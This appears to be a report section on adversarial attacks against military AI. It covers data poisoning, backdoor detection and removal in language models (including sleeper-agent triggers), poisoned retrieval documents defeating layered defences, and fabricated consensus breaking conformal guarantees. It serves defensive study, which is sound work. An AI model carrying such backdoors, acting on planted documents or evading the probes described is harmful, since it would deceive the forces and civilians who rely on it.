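### Malfunction, attack and escalation

When a system gives a wrong answer in a crisis, its owner has to decide whether someone caused it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe published on 29 September for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, examines how this uncertainty could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, whether by striking first or escalating a conflict.

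RAND Europe analysed five scenarios in which adversaries attack AI systems in armed forces or critical national infrastructure. It drew five main findings from them:

- If adversaries and allies believe that British AI systems are vulnerable, British defence becomes less credible to both.
- Attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence in favour of the attacker.
- A victim may be unable to tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack, or to establish who was responsible, which invites miscalculation and mistrust.
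- Cheaper and more widely available methods bring in non-state attackers and make attribution harder still.
- Conventional and nuclear forces share some command and communication systems, so an attack meant for conventional forces could disrupt nuclear ones by accident and risk escalation.

The finding on credibility concerns what others believe, so an adversary might do some damage just by claiming to have poisoned a system. The system's owner would struggle to disprove the claim, because tests may miss a backdoor.

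Even when a warning system's error has suspicious timing, a malfunction can be a more likely cause than an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the system makes 20 serious errors of its own for every one that an adversary causes. With no other information, the chance that a given error is an attack is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Now suppose the error comes just before a rival's ships leave port, and that 80 per cent of attacks but only 5 per cent of ordinary errors have such timing. The odds of an attack rise sixteenfold, from 1:20 to 16:20. The probability of an attack is then about 44 per cent, so a malfunction is still slightly more likely.

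The same confusion can affect the country targeted by a mistaken action. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have seen an armed boarding during a war, with no way to know that a chatbot's answer was behind it. If the United States had then blamed a software error, that might have sounded like an excuse. To reduce this danger, RAND recommends clear red lines and channels of communication with adversaries, as well as reviews after serious incidents and fallback options for when a system fails.

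The findings come from scenarios, which can show how a crisis might unfold but not how likely it is. The Atlantic Council is less inclined to treat AI as a separate cause of escalation. In its NATO study, it concludes that states will continue to respond to effects on the ground, such as the choice of target, physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved, though it accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and misperception. The two studies are compatible, because China would have reacted to the boarding itself, but there would have been no plan to board without the chatbot's answer.

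### Harm to civilians who use the same data

Civilians also rely on many of the commercial and public sources that armed forces feed into decision-support systems. Homeland Security Newswire argues that an armed force that poisons an opponent's data, intending only to fool a targeting system, could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and perhaps escalation.

An adversary might add false tracks to a commercial shipping database to make a navy misjudge traffic in a remote strait. Insurers may use the same database to set prices, ports to plan arrivals, and rescue services to find ships in trouble. The navy can check a suspicious track against its own radar, but a small port may have no second source, so the false tracks could harm the port more than the navy. GPS interference in the Gulf also presumably affected mostly civilian ships.

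Civilians can also suffer when a data poisoning attack succeeds. The Minab strike followed an unintentional failure to update a database, but an adversary could cause a similar disaster by altering target locations or removing a hospital from a no-strike list. The force that fired would still have a duty to verify its targets. The adversary might welcome the result, since the world would first blame the country whose missile hit the building.

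Spillover depends on the method. False records in a database that only one navy uses will mostly affect that navy's decisions. A false document on the open web can reach anyone whose search or chatbot finds it, and its author cannot recall the copies. The routes an attacker can reach most easily are therefore often the ones most likely to harm people outside the conflict.

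## Checking, filtering and outvoting suspect data

An armed force can control what its own systems accept, even though nobody can recall every copy of a false document. It can check data on arrival, filter them before training, limit how much any one record can affect a model, inspect the finished model for backdoors and screen the documents that a language model retrieves. Several of these defences are least effective where data are sparse.

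### Provenance and digital signatures

A provenance record for a radar recording might list which ship made it, when, which programs processed it and which analyst labelled it. A digital signature lets the navy detect later changes to the recording. The supplier's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file (a hash), which changes if anyone alters even one character, and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The navy uses a matching public key to check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it.

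Hashes would stop the cheap attack that uses expired web addresses to replace pictures in image collections. If a collection's publisher stored a hash of each original picture, developers could reject any picture that didn't match its hash. They would also lose genuine pictures that a website had only resized.

A record with a valid signature can still be false. A Wikipedia snapshot can be a perfect copy of an article that someone falsified minutes earlier, and a navy's radar can correctly sign its recording of a disguised warship. An insider with access to the secret key can also sign false records.

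Provenance also helps after an attack is discovered. If the navy learns that an adversary controlled one supplier, it can find that supplier's records, remove them and retrain the model. It can also see that four units' summaries all came from one informant and count them as one report. Hershkovitz argues that agencies should require provenance and integrity controls when people create datasets and models, not only when a system enters service. He considers perfect trust unattainable, so the practical aim is to know where data came from and how much confidence they deserve.

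However, if the navy accepted only records with a complete history, it might have to reject the commercial and public data that make up most of what it has on the remote strait.

### Filters that remove suspicious records

Filters look for false records by their effect on a model or their difference from other records. Loss-based trimming removes the records the model fits worst, which are those with the highest loss. An engineer first estimates how many records are false, say 40. The program trains a model on all the records, sets aside the 40 with the highest loss and trains again on the rest. It then recalculates the loss for every record and repeats the trimming and retraining until it sets aside the same 40 records as in the previous round.

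SEVER, another filter, examines how each record would change the model's parameters during training and removes records whose changes would be unusually large and in the same direction.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for backdoors by examining the model's internal response to each record. Activation clustering sorts these responses into groups and treats an odd group as suspect. The spectral method finds the main direction in which the responses vary and removes the records whose responses lie furthest along it.

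Jagielski and colleagues tested these filters against their subpopulation attacks. They gave trimming and SEVER the exact number of false records, which a real defender would not know. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose for four groups of portraits when each group had twice as many false records as genuine ones.

| Group | No filter | Trimming | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
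| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

Trimming repaired the first group completely and made the fourth slightly worse. A defender would not know which result to expect, because the attacker chooses the group.

The two backdoor filters did worse. The next table shows their results for the worst-hit group in the portraits and in a collection of film reviews.

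| Data and filter | False records found | Share of all training data removed | Rise in group's error before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 points |
| Portraits, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 points |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 points |
| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 points |

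Activation clustering found every false portrait, but it discarded roughly 1,800 images to remove a few dozen false ones. Losing so much genuine data left the group's error rate almost as high as before. On the film reviews, the spectral method removed 15 per cent of the data but only 13.3 per cent of the false records, about as many as random selection would have removed.

Trimming can also remove genuine records and keep false ones. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with three artificial groups of 20 genuine records each, one of which also receives 30 false records. The first model fits the 30 false records, so the 20 genuine records have the highest loss in that group. Trimming then removes genuine records as the apparent attack, and the next model is even more biased.

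### How a filter can create a data gap

A filter that looks for unusual records can mistake genuine records of rare situations for false ones, because they are unusual too. Suppose a navy has 10,000 records, of which 20 genuine and 20 false ones describe winter traffic in the remote strait. If a filter discards the most unusual 1 per cent, it removes 100 records, and all 40 winter records could be among them. The navy would then be rid of the false records but have no data on winter traffic in the strait.

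This might help little, as the Beta(1,1) calculation shows. Suppose attacks followed 2 of the 20 genuine episodes, and all 20 false records list an attack.

| Records that remain | Estimated chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 20 genuine | 13.6% |
| 20 genuine and 20 false | 54.8% |
| None | 50.0% |

The filtered estimate is nearly as wrong as the poisoned one. It is less misleading only if the system also reports the uncertainty range, which now runs from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent. That result might satisfy an adversary who mainly wants to keep the navy ignorant of the strait.

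The navy could instead discard the most unusual 1 per cent within each strait and season. That would protect the genuine winter records, but 1 per cent of 40 is less than one record, so nearly all the false ones would stay. The filter would probably be more useful for choosing which records people check. An analyst can examine 100 records in a reasonable time, and may have other evidence about what happened in those episodes. AutoDetect, the TNO patch detector, may need a similar human check, since its autoencoder could also handle rare but genuine scenery poorly.

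Attackers can also adapt to a filter once they know how it works. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes poisoning research as something of a "cat and mouse" game, in which stronger attacks quickly break new defences. This is the main reason for interest in defences with a mathematical guarantee.

### Voting among separately trained models

The best-known guarantee comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The method divides the training records into separate shares, trains one model on each share and gives the answer that most models choose. It assigns each record to a share using a hash of that record alone, so an attacker who adds a record cannot move any others to a different share.

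Each added or removed record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "harmless". Every model that switches reduces the lead by two, so 15 switches produce a 25–25 tie. The answer survives 15 added records if ties go to "harmless" and 14 if they go to "hostile". A 27–23 vote survives only two, or one under the less favourable tie rule. In general, an answer withstands

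(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

changes, rounded down, after subtracting one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Levine and Feizi call this number a certificate. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, possibly in a different share. The 40–10 vote therefore withstands seven altered records.

The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, because it assumes that every false record changes one model's vote. It also applies to each answer separately, so a duty officer could see that one "harmless" verdict would survive 15 false records and another only one.

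The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of records that could be added or removed with half the test images still having a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
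|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half their number, but the individual models get worse and agree less often. For the photographs and traffic signs, using more models reduced both accuracy and protection. The nine changes certified for the photographs are far fewer than the 126 false images in Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the same collection, so the certificate does not cover that attack, although the vote might withstand it in practice.

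If an attacker can change labels but not add, remove or alter the images, the guarantee becomes much stronger. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89 per cent of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 false labels at the same halfway point. This version might suit a navy that trusts its own sensors but pays outsiders to label the recordings. It would not protect against the disguised vessels in the remote strait, because their passages add new recordings to the data.

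### When most of the voters have no evidence

Partition voting works badly for rare cases. If the navy divides the remote strait's ten genuine episodes among 50 models, at least 40 models get none. Those models can judge the strait only by its resemblance to the busy one. They might all classify a hostile group of ships as "harmless", and a 48–2 vote for that answer would have a certificate of 23. The certificate guarantees that 23 or fewer false records did not cause the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

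Giving all ten episodes to every model would solve this problem but remove the protection, because a single false record about the remote strait would reach all 50 models. The navy could instead train only five models and give each two of the ten episodes. But two episodes are very little to learn from, and even a unanimous answer would withstand only two added records.

The same limit appears in data about networks, such as records of who communicates with whom. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that labels and links were so sparse that the researchers could typically use only about ten partitions when an attacker might falsify both. With so few partitions, they got "hardly any usable certified accuracy" against even one false label or link.

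In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) suggest choosing the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. If a model needs 200 examples to do a task adequately, 10,000 records can support about 50 models. The lethal dose conjecture contains the same ratio. If the conjecture is true, no other defence can do much better than partition voting with models that learn from few examples.

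Developers can therefore strengthen the vote by finding models that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. Changing only the type of augmentation doubled the number of false records the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. This would help with the remote strait only if the altered episodes were realistic. A program can safely shift or flip a photograph, but it is less clear how to alter a record of ships' movements without changing its meaning.

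Training many small models can take less time than training one large one. Wang and Feizi used about 1.28 million images and made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 of these models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Classification was slower, taking 119 seconds instead of 15 for 50,000 images in one test, because every model had to process each image.

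*Run-Off Election* later refined the method by adding a second round in which all the models choose between the two leading answers, which improves the guarantees. The basic certificate assumes that one false record is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models' internals to calculate the worst case for false labels more precisely.

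*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a voting method in which 20 language models choose each successive word or part of a word. In one test, the researchers manipulated 10 per cent of the data used to train a small model on which answers people prefer. An attack built around the word "Trump" succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.5 per cent against the 20. This result is for one existing attack and is not a guarantee. A force would need to train all the models itself, so it could not apply the method to a finished commercial model.

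### Finding backdoors in finished models

A force that buys a finished model usually cannot filter its training data and has to inspect the model itself. Jagielski and colleagues describe a method for image models that measures the smallest change needed to make the model assign other inputs to a given class. A class that needs an unusually small change may have a backdoor, because a small trigger can be enough to put an input in that class. A subpopulation attack leaves no trigger for this method to find.

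Language models are harder to search because a trigger could be almost any phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first extracts text the model has memorised, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out distinctive fragments, scores them for three signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no retraining and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

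According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about one chance in 18 of passing them all. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, a task where the output varies. An enemy who wanted plausible but false assessments would also need a backdoor whose output varies.

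The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters. The scanner does not work on proprietary models, so an armed force could not use it on the versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, though their developers might be able to run something similar. The method also works only if the model has memorised the trigger. A backdoor that responded to a general situation, such as any question about a blockade, might have no fixed phrase to extract.

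Other methods look for clues to a trigger instead of the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public model that produces a hostile message when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top-ranked group of phrases included "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

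*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), by contrast, found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour. If that is common, testers do not have to guess the exact trigger, but an ordinary user might also set off a backdoor by accident. The two studies examined different models and attacks, so a tester cannot assume that a close but inexact guess will reveal a backdoor.

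A defender may also be able to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, or probes, that read a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. The probes separated harmful from normal cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. However, the same researchers built both the backdoors and the tests, and an attacker who knew about the probes might design a backdoor to avoid them.

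### Removing a backdoor

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Some of them did not control the switch, but disabling certain other features suppressed it.

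The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that the backdoors were especially persistent in models trained to reason step by step. Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised technique, alters the model's internal activity during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this technique removed backdoors more effectively in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, but that it provides no general guarantee.

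Pruning removes internal units that seem to be part of the backdoor. Some versions look for units that are inactive on clean data, which could cause the same problem as filtering. A unit that stays inactive during tests on the busy strait may belong to a backdoor, or it may be one of the few that respond to the remote strait. Hershkovitz considers pruning and other repairs to finished models immature and costly. If a force has a trustworthy earlier version of a model and good provenance records, retraining from that version without the suspect data may be safer than repairing the current one.

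### Defences for retrieved documents

Several obvious checks fail against documents planted in the *PoisonedRAG* attack. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) finds that rewording the question and screening for unnatural text are both ineffective. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains why these and two other checks fell short in the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments.

| Check | Result | Reason |
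|---|---|---|
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | Worse than guessing | A language model wrote the false text, so it reads naturally |
| Reword the question | Attack still succeeds 79–93% of the time | The false text matches the question's meaning, not just its wording |
| Remove duplicate documents | No effect | Each false document has different wording |
| Fetch 50 documents instead of a few | Attack still succeeds 41% of the time | The model continues to give the false text heavy weight |

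Mohanty and colleagues therefore combined three layers of defence. The first screens documents before they enter the library, the second ranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different companies. They tested the system on a library of nearly 2.7 million passages. It cut the original attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent.

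They then changed how the false documents were presented, without changing the false claims. All 500 test documents passed the first layer. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with all three layers and 56 per cent of the time with no defence. On a second collection, the figures were 85 and 86 per cent.

The second and third layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved documents. All three language models read the same false text, so their agreement provided little independent evidence. In one test, the models agreed 96 per cent of the time, and the attack succeeded almost every time.

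Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that the system would work as long as fewer than half the retrieved documents were false, but on their main collection the limit was about 21 per cent. The attack succeeded 13 per cent of the time when one document in five was false, and 42 per cent of the time when two in five were.

Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG a more principled approach. It has a language model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. A false document can affect only the answer based on it, so the method can guarantee its result against a limited number of false documents, much as partition voting does for training data. It is less suited to questions that need facts from more than one document.

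In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an adapted version of RobustRAG, along with TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between the rest. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. With one planted passage per question, the adapted RobustRAG reduced the number of false answers the model endorsed from 42 to 20 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, it prevented 15 answers that contained the attacker's claim but introduced 15 others, probably because HotpotQA's questions are designed to require facts from several documents.

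The same study found that common ways of scoring a defence can mislead. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 new ones. When Dahal and Xiong read these answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. In a language model's assessment of all the answers, TrustRAG cut endorsements of the false claim from 35 to 11.

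Dahal and Xiong found that telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse the false claim more often. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. An instruction worked better in the earlier tests on AI research agents, but it gave the agents something specific to check, the provenance of each dataset.

Detectors that look for odd documents can also fail when most of the documents are false. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one detector intercepted 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was planted but none when five were, presumably because the false passages no longer stood out.

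Adding more defences does not necessarily solve this. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers almost always test defences one at a time, so the benefit of combining them is usually assumed. Two layers may catch the same documents. The paper also notes that the methods it reviews compare sources with one another and do not check values against an authoritative table. A navy could check some facts this way, such as a ship's length or registration, but no such table exists for an enemy's intentions.

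Answering from each report separately would not be enough in the remote strait, where false reports can fill three of the five places in the navy's search results. If the system only counted the answers, the false claim would win three to two. Giving more weight to reports with trusted provenance could reverse that result if the two genuine reports came from the navy's own ships and the other three from unknown websites.

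## Finding data gaps and declining to answer in them

Filters and votes cannot supply evidence that a navy never collected, such as winter records from the remote strait. But a developer can find many of these gaps before a system enters service and can design the system to abstain (withhold a recommendation) when a case falls into one.

### Counting what the data hold

The simplest way for a developer to find data gaps is to list the attributes that could change the right answer, such as region, season, sensor and type of ship, and count the records for each combination. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed efficient ways to find the combinations with too few records and to calculate the least extra data needed to fill those gaps. They also noted that poor coverage can leave room for adversarial attacks.

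Two straits, four seasons, three sensors and five types of ship make 120 combinations, so the navy's 1,010 episodes average about eight in each. *Chameleon* (2024) gives 50 records as an example of a minimum, and at most 20 of the navy's combinations could reach it. To keep the list manageable, the method reports only the broadest groups that fall below the minimum. The remote strait has only ten episodes, so the list includes it once and omits the 60 smaller combinations within it.

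An attribute can't be counted in a dataset if it was never recorded. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used a model that matches images with short descriptions to add missing labels such as "night" or "winter". In a collection of wildlife-camera pictures, the model found 95 per cent of the night images, and 95 per cent of the images it labelled as night were correct. This method can only detect conditions that someone has thought to describe.

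The map shows where new data would help most. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) describes a system for detecting drowsy drivers that performed worse on people who wore glasses. The difference shrank as the researchers added more pictures of them. By the same logic, a winter of patrols over the remote strait should help the navy more than another thousand episodes from the busy one. But an adversary that notices the patrols learns where the navy's data were thin, and can stage harmless-looking passages for the aircraft to record. The navy would also have to keep the map secret. Patrols cannot record equipment that the adversary keeps hidden until a war.

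### Testing each group separately

A developer should also score each group separately, but small groups make this difficult. If the system judges all ten remote episodes correctly, its true error rate there could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the navy would need 59 correct judgments in a row.

Existing test sets often contain too few of the relevant cases to reveal such gaps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes researchers who wanted to test commercial face-analysis programs on women with darker skin. Such women made up 7.4 per cent of one standard test set and 4.4 per cent of another, so the researchers had to build their own.

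A buyer who sees only an overall score can choose the wrong model. Hashemi and colleagues compared two models that decide whether a wildlife picture contains an animal. One had trained only on daytime images and the other on both day and night images. The original test set held 864 day images and 100 night images. The table gives the models' F1 scores out of 100.

| Test images | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
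|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Real night images alone | 7.3 | 44.5 |
| Original set plus synthetic night images | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| Original set plus more real night images | 60.3 | 64.5 |

The daytime model won on the original set, although it was almost useless at night.

### Synthetic data and simulation

The synthetic images in that test came from a program that turned daytime pictures into night ones. They reversed the ranking and led to the same choice as real night images, and a second test on driving pictures had the same result. However, the program had been trained on real night images. The method can add to a small set of real examples, but a navy with no winter records would have nothing to train such a program on.

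Physics-based simulation needs fewer examples, but the results may not carry over to real sensors. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained models on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle. Although the simulations carefully matched real images in viewing angle and sensor settings, the models identified only 11 to 26 per cent of the real vehicles, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy to between 73 and 92 per cent. The researchers chose the amount of noise by testing on real images, so this remedy also required real data.

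When simulated records are added to genuine ones, the designers' assumptions can dominate the resulting estimate. Suppose the navy fills its gap with 1,000 simulated episodes from the remote strait, and the designers assumed that attacks follow 2 per cent of gatherings. Adding the genuine record of 1 attack in 10 gives 21 attacks in 1,010 episodes. The Beta(1,1) estimate falls from 16.7 to 2.2 per cent, and its 95 per cent range shrinks from about 2–41 per cent to about 1.4–3.2 per cent. The estimate now mostly reflects the designers' assumption, and its narrower range is not based on any new evidence about the strait. Simulated records are safer for testing how a system responds to a stated assumption than for estimating how often something happens. A gap map should count them separately from genuine ones.

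### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A map covers only the gaps that a developer looked for. A detector instead flags out-of-distribution inputs during use. It can measure several things:

- **Distance:** how far the input lies from the training examples, usually in the model's internal representation.
- **Density:** how probable the input is according to a second model that describes the training data.
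- **Disagreement:** how much the answers of several separately trained models differ.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods do not test whether an input comes from a new source, which is what a user wants to know. They trained a network to distinguish aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common distance measure scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented the two alike. A system trained on fishing boats and merchant ships could represent a new missile boat as a fishing boat for the same reason.

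A detector can also use the model's confidence, but this is often high even for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 image models. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the detectors also accepted an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

Density measures how common an input is in the training data, but detection also depends on how common the input would be in whatever other source it came from, which nobody knows in advance. In one experiment, detection steadily improved as Li and colleagues deliberately made their description of the training data less accurate.

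Disagreement is useful because models trained on the same data often disagree more in situations those data cover poorly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats it as a rough sign of uncertainty, not a complete test for anomalies. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that a related measure, which reflects how uncertain a model's parameters remain given the data, became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data grew. A thousand more episodes from the busy strait might therefore make the navy's models agree more about the remote strait without teaching them anything about it.

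Developers can try to repair these detectors by training a model to be unsure about deliberately strange images, but in one test this cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. Adding a "none of these" answer worked only when the strange examples in training resembled those that appeared later. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but even the largest could not distinguish some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

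Detecting an unfamiliar input is also different from predicting an error. Rainey and colleagues ran a distance detector on four of their radar models, all trained on the noisy simulated images.

| Images shown to the models | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
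| Household objects or random noise | 100% | – |

A system that abstained on every flagged image would have rejected many simulated images that the models classified well and accepted most of the real ones, on which the models made more mistakes. However, among the real images from similar angles, all four models were less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. One model was 52 per cent accurate on the flagged images and 76 per cent on the others. The detector also flagged every household object, but an adversary's warship will look much more like other ships than a household object does.

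### When an attacker has filled the gap

These methods check whether the training data contain similar records, but not whether those records are true. Suppose an adversary plants 40 plausible records of winter traffic in the remote strait, all labelled harmless. The count for the strait rises from 10 to 50, which meets the minimum in the earlier example. A hostile winter convoy is now closer to its nearest training records, and the estimated density around it rises.

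The false records also remove disagreement among the models. Developers often train each model on a random resample of the same records. A resample misses any given record about 37 per cent of the time, but the chance that it misses all 40 false records is negligible, so every model learns the same false pattern. If the navy instead divided its records among 50 models, the 40 false records would reach about 28 models on average, which is still a majority.

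A good detector might have alerted the duty officer that the system had no data on winter convoys, but after the attack it classifies them as familiar. A map that counts independent sources as well as records would offer some protection, because 40 records from one supplier in one month would count as a single source. Comparing the map with older copies would also show that a long-standing gap had suddenly filled, which is a good reason to have an analyst check the new records.

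### Answer sets with a guaranteed average

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. It works with any classifier. The developer sets aside some cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and records the probability the model assigned to the correct answer in each.

Suppose the navy uses 99 calibration cases and wants the right answer in the set at least 90 per cent of the time. It takes the tenth-lowest of those 99 probabilities as its threshold, say 0.25. For each new case, the set includes every answer that the model rates at least that likely. If the model rates a group of ships 50 per cent likely to be merchant vessels, 35 per cent fishing boats and 15 per cent hostile, the set is "merchant or fishing". A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.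 A simple abstention rule is to recommend an action when the set holds one answer and pass the case to a person when it holds more.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. If rare cases make up 2 per cent of the total, a system can cover 92 per cent of the common cases and none of the rare ones and still average 0.98 × 92 = 90.2 per cent. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give a general limit on how far a group's coverage can fall below the target when one threshold serves everyone:

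allowed miss rate × (1 − group's share) / group's share

With an allowed miss rate of 10 per cent, a group that makes up half of all cases can fall at most 10 points short of the 90 per cent target, and one that makes up a fifth can fall up to 40 points short. The formula gives no protection to a group with a share of 10 per cent or less, such as the remote strait, which supplies about 1 per cent of the navy's episodes.

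Zhong and colleagues also checked real forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. In 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and target, a standard method's coverage of the highest-risk group fell below the target, even though average coverage across all patients met it. In one model, coverage for patients with severe symptoms was 82.5 per cent against a target of 90 per cent.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but it is limited when groups are small. A group with n calibration cases can have coverage of at most n/(n + 1) unless the system lists every possible answer. A 95 per cent target therefore needs at least 19 cases. The remote strait's ten episodes allow at most 91 per cent, and only if the navy uses them all for calibration and none for training. For the same patients with severe symptoms, a separate threshold lowered coverage further, to 77.5 per cent. *Socio-Conformal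 Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports a similar problem across 12 groups of survey respondents. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst-served group from 86.7 to 92.5 per cent but widened the overall gap between groups, because thresholds based on few cases were too sensitive to chance variation.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases and calibration cases are alike enough for their order to make no difference. An adversary can break this assumption by behaving in a new way or by changing what the model reads. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone, then showed them the same questions with a fabricated discussion in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. An attacker who did not know the right answers targeted the 10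 per cent of questions on which the models were least confident. This cut coverage on those questions from 92.2 to 51.9 per cent, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1 to 86.0 per cent.

The rule for passing cases to a person also failed. When the false discussion changed a right answer into a wrong one, the combined system's set contained only the wrong answer 12 per cent of the time, and in those cases it would have acted without asking anyone. For the largest model tested, the figure was 71 per cent. Planted reports that all agree might affect a military system in the same way, although Hu and Su did not test this.

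Poisoning can also reach the calibration cases. With ten genuine remote-strait cases and a 90 per cent target, the threshold is the lowest of the ten probabilities. If an adversary adds one case with a false label to which the model gave a probability of only 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.02 and nearly every answer enters every set. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit such damage by calibrating several sets on separate shares of the data and keeping only answers that enough of the sets include, but ten cases are too few to divide usefully.

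### What a commander receives instead of an answer

When a system abstains, the commander avoids a bad recommendation but still has to reach a decision some other way. Suppose a missed attack counts as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as a loss of 5, and a review by an analyst, who always finds the right answer, as a loss of 2.

| Chance of attack | Expected cost of ignoring it | Expected cost of raising the alarm | Cost of a review | Cheapest choice |
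|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Ignore |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Review |
| 70% | 70 | 1.5 | 2 | Raise the alarm |

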